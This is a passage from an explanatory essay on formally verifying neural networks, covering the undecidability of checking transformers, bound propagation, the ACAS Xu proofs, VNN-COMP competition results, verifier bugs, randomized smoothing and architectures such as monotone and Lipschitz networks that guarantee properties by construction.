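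They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder in a class that theorists commonly study, whether the encoder accepts any text at all. These encoders have detailed information about each token's position and use hard attention, in which each position draws only on the positions with the highest score. The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which the task is to decide whether a set of tiles, with rules about which may sit next to each other, has a complete arrangement of any size with the right first and last tiles. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle. An encoder with four layers can read a text as a list of tiles, use attention to find each tile's neighbours, and accept only a correct arrangement, so deciding whether it accepts any text would solve the puzzle. The problem stays undecidable at "log precision", where the number of bits per value grows slowly with the length of the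 text.

It was unclear whether this depended on hard attention. Language models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) found in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that whether a model accepts any text is undecidable even with two softmax layers and no information about word order. Such a model can count how often each token occurs and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. It then accepts some text only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and deciding whether such a solution exists is another undecidable problem.

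Two restrictions make the question decidable. The first is a maximum text length, which software can enforce by refusing anything longer. The problem is then NP-complete when the maximum length is written in unary and NEXP-complete when it is written in binary, the same pattern as for steps in the width-4 network.

The second is fixed-width arithmetic, which stores every value in the same number of bits however long the text is, as ordinary computer hardware does. With *b* bits there are only 2^*b* possible values, so an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If the position information also repeats at regular intervals, a very long accepted text must contain stretches that one can cut out without changing the answer. So if the encoder accepts anything, it accepts some text of at most exponential length, and the problem is in NEXP. With arbitrary position information,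 the problem is still decidable but at least as hard as any problem in NEXP.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that fixed-precision transformers can be even harder to check. In the paper's model, each position attends to exactly one other position and can look back for the most recent match, which the encoders in the NEXP result cannot do. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, and a manufacturer would want to check this after an update that should leave behaviour unchanged.

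Checking is difficult because even the shortest text a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. Suppose a transformer accepts only texts made of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. At each block, attention looks back to the previous one and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks, and each extra bit in the numbering doubles the number of blocks while making the transformer only slightly larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such sequences into rows and have the transformer also check each block against the block with the same number in the previous row. For any *n*, this gives a transformer whose size is polynomial in *n* but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols, which is about 10^308 for *n* = 10.

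The problem drops to NEXP if the design changes slightly, so that attention can look only backward and always picks the earliest match instead of the most recent. Using a finite automaton is a larger change that makes the problem easy. A finite automaton reads a text one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether it accepts any text. But an automaton that does the same job as a transformer may have to be doubly exponentially larger, so this restriction can make the model easier to check and harder to store.

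### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Fixing the number of layers also limits what a transformer can do in one pass. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer text gets more parallel work but no more consecutive steps. Theorists compare such transformers with circuits of fixed depth. The class TC0 consists of fixed-depth circuits built from AND gates, OR gates, and gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) places encoders with softmax attention within TC0 and concludes that they probably cannot evaluate arbitrarily nested true-or-false formulas.

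According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), constant precision restricts transformers further, to AC0, even if they can write a number of reasoning steps that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether a symbol occurs an even number of times). *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists parity and majority (whether one symbol outnumbers another) among the tasks that encoders with hard attention cannot perform.

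These limits concern texts of every length, but a modest number of layers can be enough for texts of realistic length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction with *r* + 2 layers that runs any finite automaton on up to 2^*r* − 1 tokens. A two-state automaton can compute parity, so twelve layers are enough to compute it on up to 1,023 tokens, and twenty-two layers are enough for about a million.

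Written-out reasoning removes the limit on consecutive steps, because each token a language model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. To find the parity of a long list, the model can write a running answer after each item, so each pass makes only a small update. With unlimited steps, the text can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves this for softmax attention, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a model will halt. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a transformer that keeps only a fixed number of decimal places is not Turing-complete. A cap on reasoning tokens, enforced by the software that runs the model, limits the computation just as a step limit does for the width-4 network.

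In the worst case, the cost of deciding whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output compares as follows:

| Restriction | Decidable? | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network of width 4, one pass | Yes | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Width 4, repeated, step limit in unary | Yes | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Width 4, repeated, step limit in binary | Yes | NEXP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
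| Width 4, repeated, no step limit | No | No general method | Bournez and colleagues |
| Hard-attention encoder, exact or log precision, any text length | No | No general method | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Same encoder, limited text length | Yes | NP-complete (unary limit) or NEXP-complete (binary limit) | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Encoder with fixed-width arithmetic | Yes | In NEXP if position information repeats; otherwise at least NEXP-hard | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
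| Fixed precision, attention to one position, most recent match allowed | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Same, looking backward, earliest match only | Yes | In NEXP | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Finite automaton | Yes | Polynomial time | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

### Certifying behaviour from examples

All these results assume that the verifier can see the network's weights, but a hospital that buys dosing software may only be able to try inputs and look at the answers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many examples it would take to be certain that a model behaves correctly. A set of examples certifies the correct behaviour if every model of the given kind that gets them all right is also right on every other input.

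The number of tests needed to check a model depends on how much room the model has beyond what the task requires. Suppose a circuit of threshold gates, at least two layers deep, computes the right function, and we allow it one more gate. Any 30 of the input bits have 2^30 possible patterns. For each pattern, there is a faulty circuit in which the extra gate detects the pattern and forces the output to a fixed value that is wrong for at least some inputs with that pattern. The circuit is correct on every input without the pattern. Each test input contains exactly one of the patterns, so it can expose at most one of these faulty circuits. Ruling them all out therefore takes at least 2^30 tests, which is more than a billion, and the number doubles with each bit added to the pattern.

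Some of these functions need only polynomially many examples without the extra gate. For transformers, the extra capacity is one attention head in the last layer and six numbers at each position.

Accepting errors on a fixed percentage of inputs brings the number of examples needed for checking down to a polynomial, but accepting a number of errors that grows only polynomially with the input length does not. However, an attacker needs only one error, and a model with 100 input bits that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs is wrong on about 10^28 of them.

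Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such faults in models that nobody had sabotaged. They trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, with 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. They counted only models that made no errors in training and validation checks, each of which covered up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a larger set of unseen pairs, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made errors. The typical faulty model was wrong on very few inputs, with a median of 5 errors at 10 bits.

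No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models shared an error. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all of them, but a tester who didn't know where the errors were and drew examples at random would need 3,010,601, about 96 percent of the test set, to have a 95 percent chance of catching all ten models.

This is strong evidence against relying on tests alone for exact correctness, even on a task as simple as addition. It applies less to a verifier with access to the model, who could find an added gate by inspecting the circuit. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest giving testers richer feedback, such as counterexamples from a trusted verifier. They leave open whether training makes most of the possible faulty models unlikely. The 8-bit results are encouraging on this point, but nearly a third of the 12-bit models had errors.

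### Worst cases and particular networks

Like Rice's theorem, a hardness result covers a whole family of questions, so a manufacturer can't use it to determine whether its own network is one of the hard cases. Bournez and colleagues built their network to imitate a Turing machine, and they note that their analysis doesn't by itself explain how verification tools perform on trained networks.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) overlooks this difference. Yao counts the coNP-completeness of safety verification among five proofs that safe, highly capable AI is impossible, and infers that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. (A problem is coNP-complete if the opposite question, here whether an unsafe input exists, is NP-complete.) But the small dosing model belongs to a family for which verification is coNP-complete, and a computer can still check all 90,500 of its inputs in a couple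 of minutes. One of the ways forward Yao lists is to limit a system's capability until verification is feasible.

Even undecidable problems can have many easy cases. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use as a readable stand-in for transformers. Its programs make decisions by counting symbols. No algorithm can determine for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any input, but Jiang and colleagues built a verification tool on existing software for checking embedded controllers, and it handled their benchmarks. Finding each program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The benchmarks were small, such as checking that brackets match. Bergsträßer and colleagues consider practical verification of full transformers largely out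 of reach.

In practice, the computation needed to check a ReLU network depends heavily on how many units are unstable, meaning that they can be either on or off within the region being checked. A unit that stays on throughout the region adds no cases, so narrowing the operating domain can reduce the computation even if the network doesn't change. In Bollig's second example, if the software accepts only inputs between 50 and 100, the first two units are always on and only the third can switch, which leaves two linear formulas to check. In both, the error is never more than 0.69. The network was wrong by 7.9 on the wider domain, but its error is now formally guaranteed to stay within 1, provided that the software rejects every input outside the narrower domain.

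## Proofs about trained neural networks

Tools that verify trained networks avoid checking most of the on-off patterns separately by handling many inputs at once. Bound propagation computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in a region. If that range is too wide to settle the question, branch and bound splits the problem, often by treating the on and off cases of one unit separately, and computes new bounds for each part.

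### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b)

y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose *y* is an insulin dose, so the specification is that *y* never falls below zero.

The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since a + b lies between 0 and 2, so does h₂. Combining the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁ gives a lower bound on the output of 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is too loose to prove the specification, but it doesn't refute it either. No input produces that combination, because h₂ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₁ is 1 only when *a* is 1. The intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same inputs.

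Straight lines keep some of that information. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so h₁ is at most (a − b + 1)/2. The second unit never switches off, so h₂ is exactly a + b. Subtracting gives

y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.5,

which is never below −0.5. This is better than −1 but still not enough.

Splitting on the first unit finishes the proof. If it is on, then y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is never negative. If it is off, then y = a + b, which is never negative either. These two cases cover every input in the square, so the specification holds for all of them.

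In a larger network, the tool drops every branch whose bounds settle the question and splits the others again. In exact arithmetic, this method is sound because the bounds include every output the network can produce. For ReLU networks, it is also complete if the tool can run long enough to split on every unit, but the problem is NP-complete, so this can take far too long.

### The aircraft networks

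Until 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks with 300 units that were designed for practical use. They were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores each of the five advisories, with the lowest score for the best one.

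Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the inputs between them unchecked. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it runs. After it had split on about 10 percent of the units, the bounds often fixed all the others as on or off.

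Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on many networks and some on one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Two properties required that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested, in about eleven hours. It took 110 hours to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four others. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours.

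Reluplex found a real fault in one network. When the vertical separation is large and the network has just advised a weak left turn, it should either continue that advice or report "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where it did neither, which confirmed a discrepancy seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away and slower, failed on 35 of 36 networks. On reflection, the researchers accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. When a counterexample shows that a network and its specification disagree, a person still has to decide which one to change.

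The proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision would also require a world model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that looked for collision-free regions in the lookup-table version.

### What current tools can prove

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. These questions include the property that the networks never advise a strong turn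 at large vertical separation, which Reluplex had failed to settle. Verifying these networks is now routine enough that MathWorks offers MATLAB users a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds like those in the hand proof with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95 percent, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. However, 1,080 of these questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share is 92 percent. Its results varied widely between groups of networks, including some from a second, less widely supported track:

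| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice across a region of encounters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a region around known sentences | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
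| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to chosen pixels | Up to 6 hours for all 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but verifying it is less of an achievement than its size suggests, because some of its 18 questions let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units stable. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 questions about them unresolved. Their designers limited them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, but also removed the images that simple bounds could settle.

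Another benchmark isolates the effect of unstable units. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing the function it computes, so only the difficulty of the proof changes. On a set of questions, some about these rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 78 percent, PyRAT came second with 35 percent, and every other entrant settled 11 percent or less.

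*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 2026 report also measures how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained to be robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no change up to a stated size would alter the answer. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best certified accuracy was 66 percent when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. That network classified 84 percent of unaltered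 images correctly. When training and proofs allowed changes of up to 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images dropped to about 57 percent and certified accuracy to 35 percent.

Some of these figures understate the networks' robustness because the verifier ran out of time. A wider version of the first network had higher ordinary accuracy (85 percent) but lower certified accuracy (60 percent). With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 14.3 percent of images unsettled for the wide network and 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If all the unsettled images turned out to be robust, the wide network would have the higher certified accuracy, roughly 75 percent compared with 73. So it is unclear whether widening the network made it less robust or only harder to check.

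### When tools are wrong

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. The team behind α,β-CROWN contributed a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose networks in 2025 all contained violations that ordinary searches tend to miss. On its 50 questions, NeuralSAT returned 12 proofs and CORA returned 18, all of which must be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations. (It had the advantage that its own team designed the test.)

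Tools also gave conflicting answers on the CIFAR-100 classifiers. NNV reported that the specification held in 190 of 200 cases, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19 cases. NNV's developers say it can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, which may account for the conflict. NNV came first on this benchmark under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples. When the organisers allowed a numerical tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its score dropped to zero.

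α,β-CROWN had no recorded wrong answers under either rule, which is good evidence but not a proof that it is sound. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. The user would then have to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier. This would matter more as AI systems write verifiers that no person has read in full.

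### Exact proofs and inexact machines

The hand proof treats *a* and *b* as real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different processors and software libraries may use different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs on two machines.

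Rounding creates two problems. First, it can make the verifier's own calculations wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

The other problem remains even if the verifier makes no mistakes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish a bound on a network's exact output from a bound on what the deployed network computes. They built networks that detect and exploit the order or precision of operations on the machine running them, and used these networks to mislead every verifier they tested. They conclude that none of the leading verifiers they know of is sound for deployed networks, and argue that soundness would take significantly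 more computation.

These attacks require a maliciously designed network, so they matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. But rounding can also affect a verdict by accident. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another.

Developers have responded in several ways. PyRAT's team says its analysis is sound for rounded arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics card. This answers Szász and colleagues only if the analysis also covers the order of operations on the machine where the network will run. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer overturns another tool's proof, but the tool that found it still gets full points. Ladner and colleagues accept that verdicts very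 close to a limit still depend on how the reference software rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) directly addresses the arithmetic that the deployed network uses.

A safety margin can also allow for rounding error. If a proof shows that a dose stays at least 0.01 units below its limit, and the manufacturer can bound the total rounding error on the pump's processor at 0.0001, the limit also holds on the pump. This requires the manufacturer to keep the same processor and software, which is realistic for a medical device but much less so for a model that runs in many data centres.

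### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for classifiers that are too large for branch and bound. It builds a new classifier around an existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer. The method uses only the original classifier's answers, so the original's size and layers don't matter.

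*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the original classifier gives the most common answer with probability p_A, and it gives the runner-up with probability p_B. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

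where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof considers the worst case, which is the original classifier whose majority answer is easiest to change among all those with the same p_A. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the image changes. For noisy copies to fall on the same side as the image with probability p_A, the image must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the boundary. If the image moves by less than that, more than half of the copies still fall on that side, so the majority answer stays the same. Any other classifier with the same p_A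 can withstand at least as large a change.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows p_A exactly. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) explains that in practice one estimates a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, the calculation used earlier for 1,000 patient-days without a failure gives a p_A of at least 0.997, with 95 percent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.37. Ten thousand matching answers would increase it only to about 1.72, so large radii require either a lot of computation or stronger noise. Stronger noise also hides detail in the image, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

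Smoothing was the first method to make certification possible on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised the best certified accuracy from 49 to 56 percent for changes with a Euclidean length below 127/255. In an image of the usual size, with 150,528 pixel values, such a change could shift one value by about half its range, or every value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. This is a strong result by the standards of the field, although most people could not see the second kind of change.

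### What kinds of behaviour the proofs cover

Most of the image proofs concern small changes to known images. In one competition benchmark, networks recognise objects in a room, and each specification requires the label to stay the same if the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of these 100 specifications and refuted 5. The proved regions are too small to cover the movement of a camera carried by someone walking.

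A certified accuracy is only a statistical estimate for images outside the test set. A system could run the verifier on each new image and hand over to a person when the proof fails, but a verifier that needs up to 1,000 seconds is too slow for a moving vehicle. Such a proof would also show only that nearby images get the same answer, which could be wrong for all of them.

Even around a single input, a wider region can take much longer to check. For one encounter, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that changing each input by up to 0.01 would not alter the ACAS Xu advice. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because this requires comparing two copies of the network. The specification format introduced in 2026 can express properties that involve several networks, which could also help with checking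 updates.

Proofs that cover a whole operating domain exist mainly for small networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs are one example, if the software enforces the domain. Another benchmark covers controllers for systems whose state consists of two to six numbers. Its specification requires that every state in a safe set obeys the safety constraint, and that the controller never takes the system out of that set. A system that starts in the set then obeys the constraint for any length of time, because the same argument applies at each step. α,β-CROWN proved that 6 of 12 networks meet this specification and that the other 6 do not.

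The benchmark builds the world model into the network. In a similar benchmark about the stability of a small drone, the world model is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs apply to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The language networks in the competition are the small sentence classifiers in the table. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier's only input is that list. To build a specification, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways, converted all the versions and took the smallest box that contains all the results. The tool then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in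 the box.

This property is useful, but it covers only the last 4,000 parameters of a much larger system. The language model that produces the numbers is outside the proof, so an untested rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any real sentence, which makes the 647 refutations hard to interpret. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. If such a filter screened a model's outputs, it would be an action restriction, and its proof would cover the decision to block or allow a message, but not the quality or truth of the text it lets through.

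## Model designs in which a property holds by construction

A model's architecture can guarantee a property for every possible setting of its weights. One proof then covers every model with that architecture, whatever data it is trained on. By contrast, a proof about a particular network's weights no longer applies once the network is retrained, so someone has to run the verifier again. An architecture that guarantees a property also rules out some functions, possibly including the one that fits the task best.

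### Networks whose output can only rise

Suppose a lender computes credit scores with a small network and wants a guarantee that paying on time never lowers a score. The inputs are *y*, the applicant's years of on-time payments, and *m*, the number of missed payments:

h₁ = ReLU(2y − 5m + 10)

h₂ = ReLU(y − 3m)

score = 500 + 6h₁ + 4h₂

An applicant with five years of payments and one missed payment scores 598. A sixth year raises the score to 614, while a second missed payment lowers it to 560.

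No applicant can lose points by paying for longer. Both weights on *y* are positive, so an increase in *y* raises both sums. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and the last line adds the results with positive weights. The same argument applies at each layer of a deeper network, and *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses it to prove the general case. Negative weights are allowed only in the first layer, on inputs such as *m* that should lower the output. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces this design, the monotone network, to work by Archer and Wang in 1993.

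Training cannot make a weight negative, because the software adjusts a number *v* that can take any value and uses *v*² as the weight. The guarantee still holds after rounding if the processor rounds each operation correctly and adds terms in a fixed order, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

The simplest version, a ReLU network with non-negative weights, can only compute convex functions, so each extra year of payments adds at least as many points as the year before. A lender would probably want the gains to level off. Suppose the right score rises by 100 points over the first ten years and then stays flat for ten more. However many units the network has, it will be wrong by at least 25 points at year 0, 10 or 20. This is because a convex function's value at year 10 is at most the average of its values at years 0 and 20. If the errors at those two years are below 25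 points, that average is below (25 + 125)/2 = 75, so the network's score at year 10 is more than 25 points too low.

Replacing some of the ReLU units with their mirror image, −ReLU(−z), removes the problem. This unit leaves negative numbers unchanged and outputs zero for positive ones. A network can use it to compute 100 − ReLU(100 − 10y), which rises by ten points a year until year 10 and then stays at 100. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers that alternate between the two kinds of unit can approximate any monotone function. However, *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that monotone networks can need many more units than unrestricted ones to approximate the same function.

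If the true relation is monotone, restricting a network to monotone functions requires a larger network but doesn't reduce accuracy. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses this restriction for the probability that a patient has had some event, such as a relapse, by a given time. That probability can't fall as time passes, so the restriction excludes only wrong answers. If risk is lowest in the middle of a range, as the risk of death is across body weights, a monotone network will get one side of the range wrong.

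The credit guarantee is also limited to comparisons between applicants who differ only in *y*. Someone who takes out a loan to build a payment history changes other inputs too, so the score may fall.

### Networks that change slowly

Other designs limit how far the output can move when the input moves. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving its input by a distance *r* never moves its output by more than *L* × *r*. A classifier outputs a score, called a logit, for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin *M* is the difference between the highest score and the second highest.

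If the input moves by *r*, the list of logits moves by a Euclidean distance of at most *Lr*. The lead shrinks fastest when the winner's logit falls and a rival's rises by the same amount. If each changes by *t*, the list moves by √(*t*² + *t*²) = √2·*t* and the lead shrinks by 2*t*, which is √2 times as much. So the lead shrinks by at most √2·*Lr*, and the answer cannot change while

r < M/(√2·L).

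If an image scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and less for everything else, the safe distance with *L* = 1 is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354, or about 90/255. An attacker who alters a single pixel value would have to shift it by more than 90 of its 255 brightness levels to change the classification. With *L* = 100, a shift of less than one level could be enough.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on a CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with *L* = 1 has a certified distance of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

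*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but the bound grows quickly with depth, and ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024. Builders therefore keep every layer's constant at 1. One way is to use only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect inputs without changing the distances between them. In two dimensions, for example, a layer could rotate its input by an angle θ, which preserves distances whatever value of θ the layer learns.

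Some methods only add a training penalty for matrices that are not orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that this brings the matrices close to orthogonal but does not guarantee that they are orthogonal. The penalty is a training incentive, like the safety limits in the diabetes controllers that Kwon and colleagues tested, so it does not make the property hold by construction.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best published results, using a method that keeps each matrix orthogonal throughout training. The table gives the networks' ordinary accuracy and their certified accuracy for changes to the input up to a given Euclidean length.

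| Images | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with extra synthetic training images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

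On the full ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0 percent ordinary accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained for a distance of 1 instead, the figures dropped to 41.0 and 22.4 percent. Unrestricted networks with under a tenth of the parameters have exceeded 75 percent ordinary accuracy since 2015, so the restriction substantially lowers accuracy on varied photographs. Randomized smoothing loses less accuracy. In 2019 it certified 56 percent on ImageNet for changes three and a half times as large as 36/255, though its guarantee is only statistical.

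In return, the Lipschitz design gives certificates that are certain and fast to compute. A certificate needs only the logits, which the network computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For every camera frame, a vehicle could calculate an amount of change guaranteed not to alter the network's answer, and slow down when that amount is too small. More training data also improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent.

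Like the verifiers' proofs about image classifiers, a certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. The program that issues certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one widely used certifier. A demonstration model appeared to be robust on 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than would be possible if that figure were correct. A common shortcut for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes *L* too small and the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains with reduced precision, so its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

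None of this carries over easily to language models. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, and products have no fixed Lipschitz constant. For example, squaring a number turns a step from 1 to 2 into a change of 3, but a step from 100 to 101 into a change of 201. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for other image networks. For text, they cite a method for another type of classifier that certifies that the answer stays the same after a certain number of edits to the input.

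### Models that people can read

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(years of payments) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(income) + …

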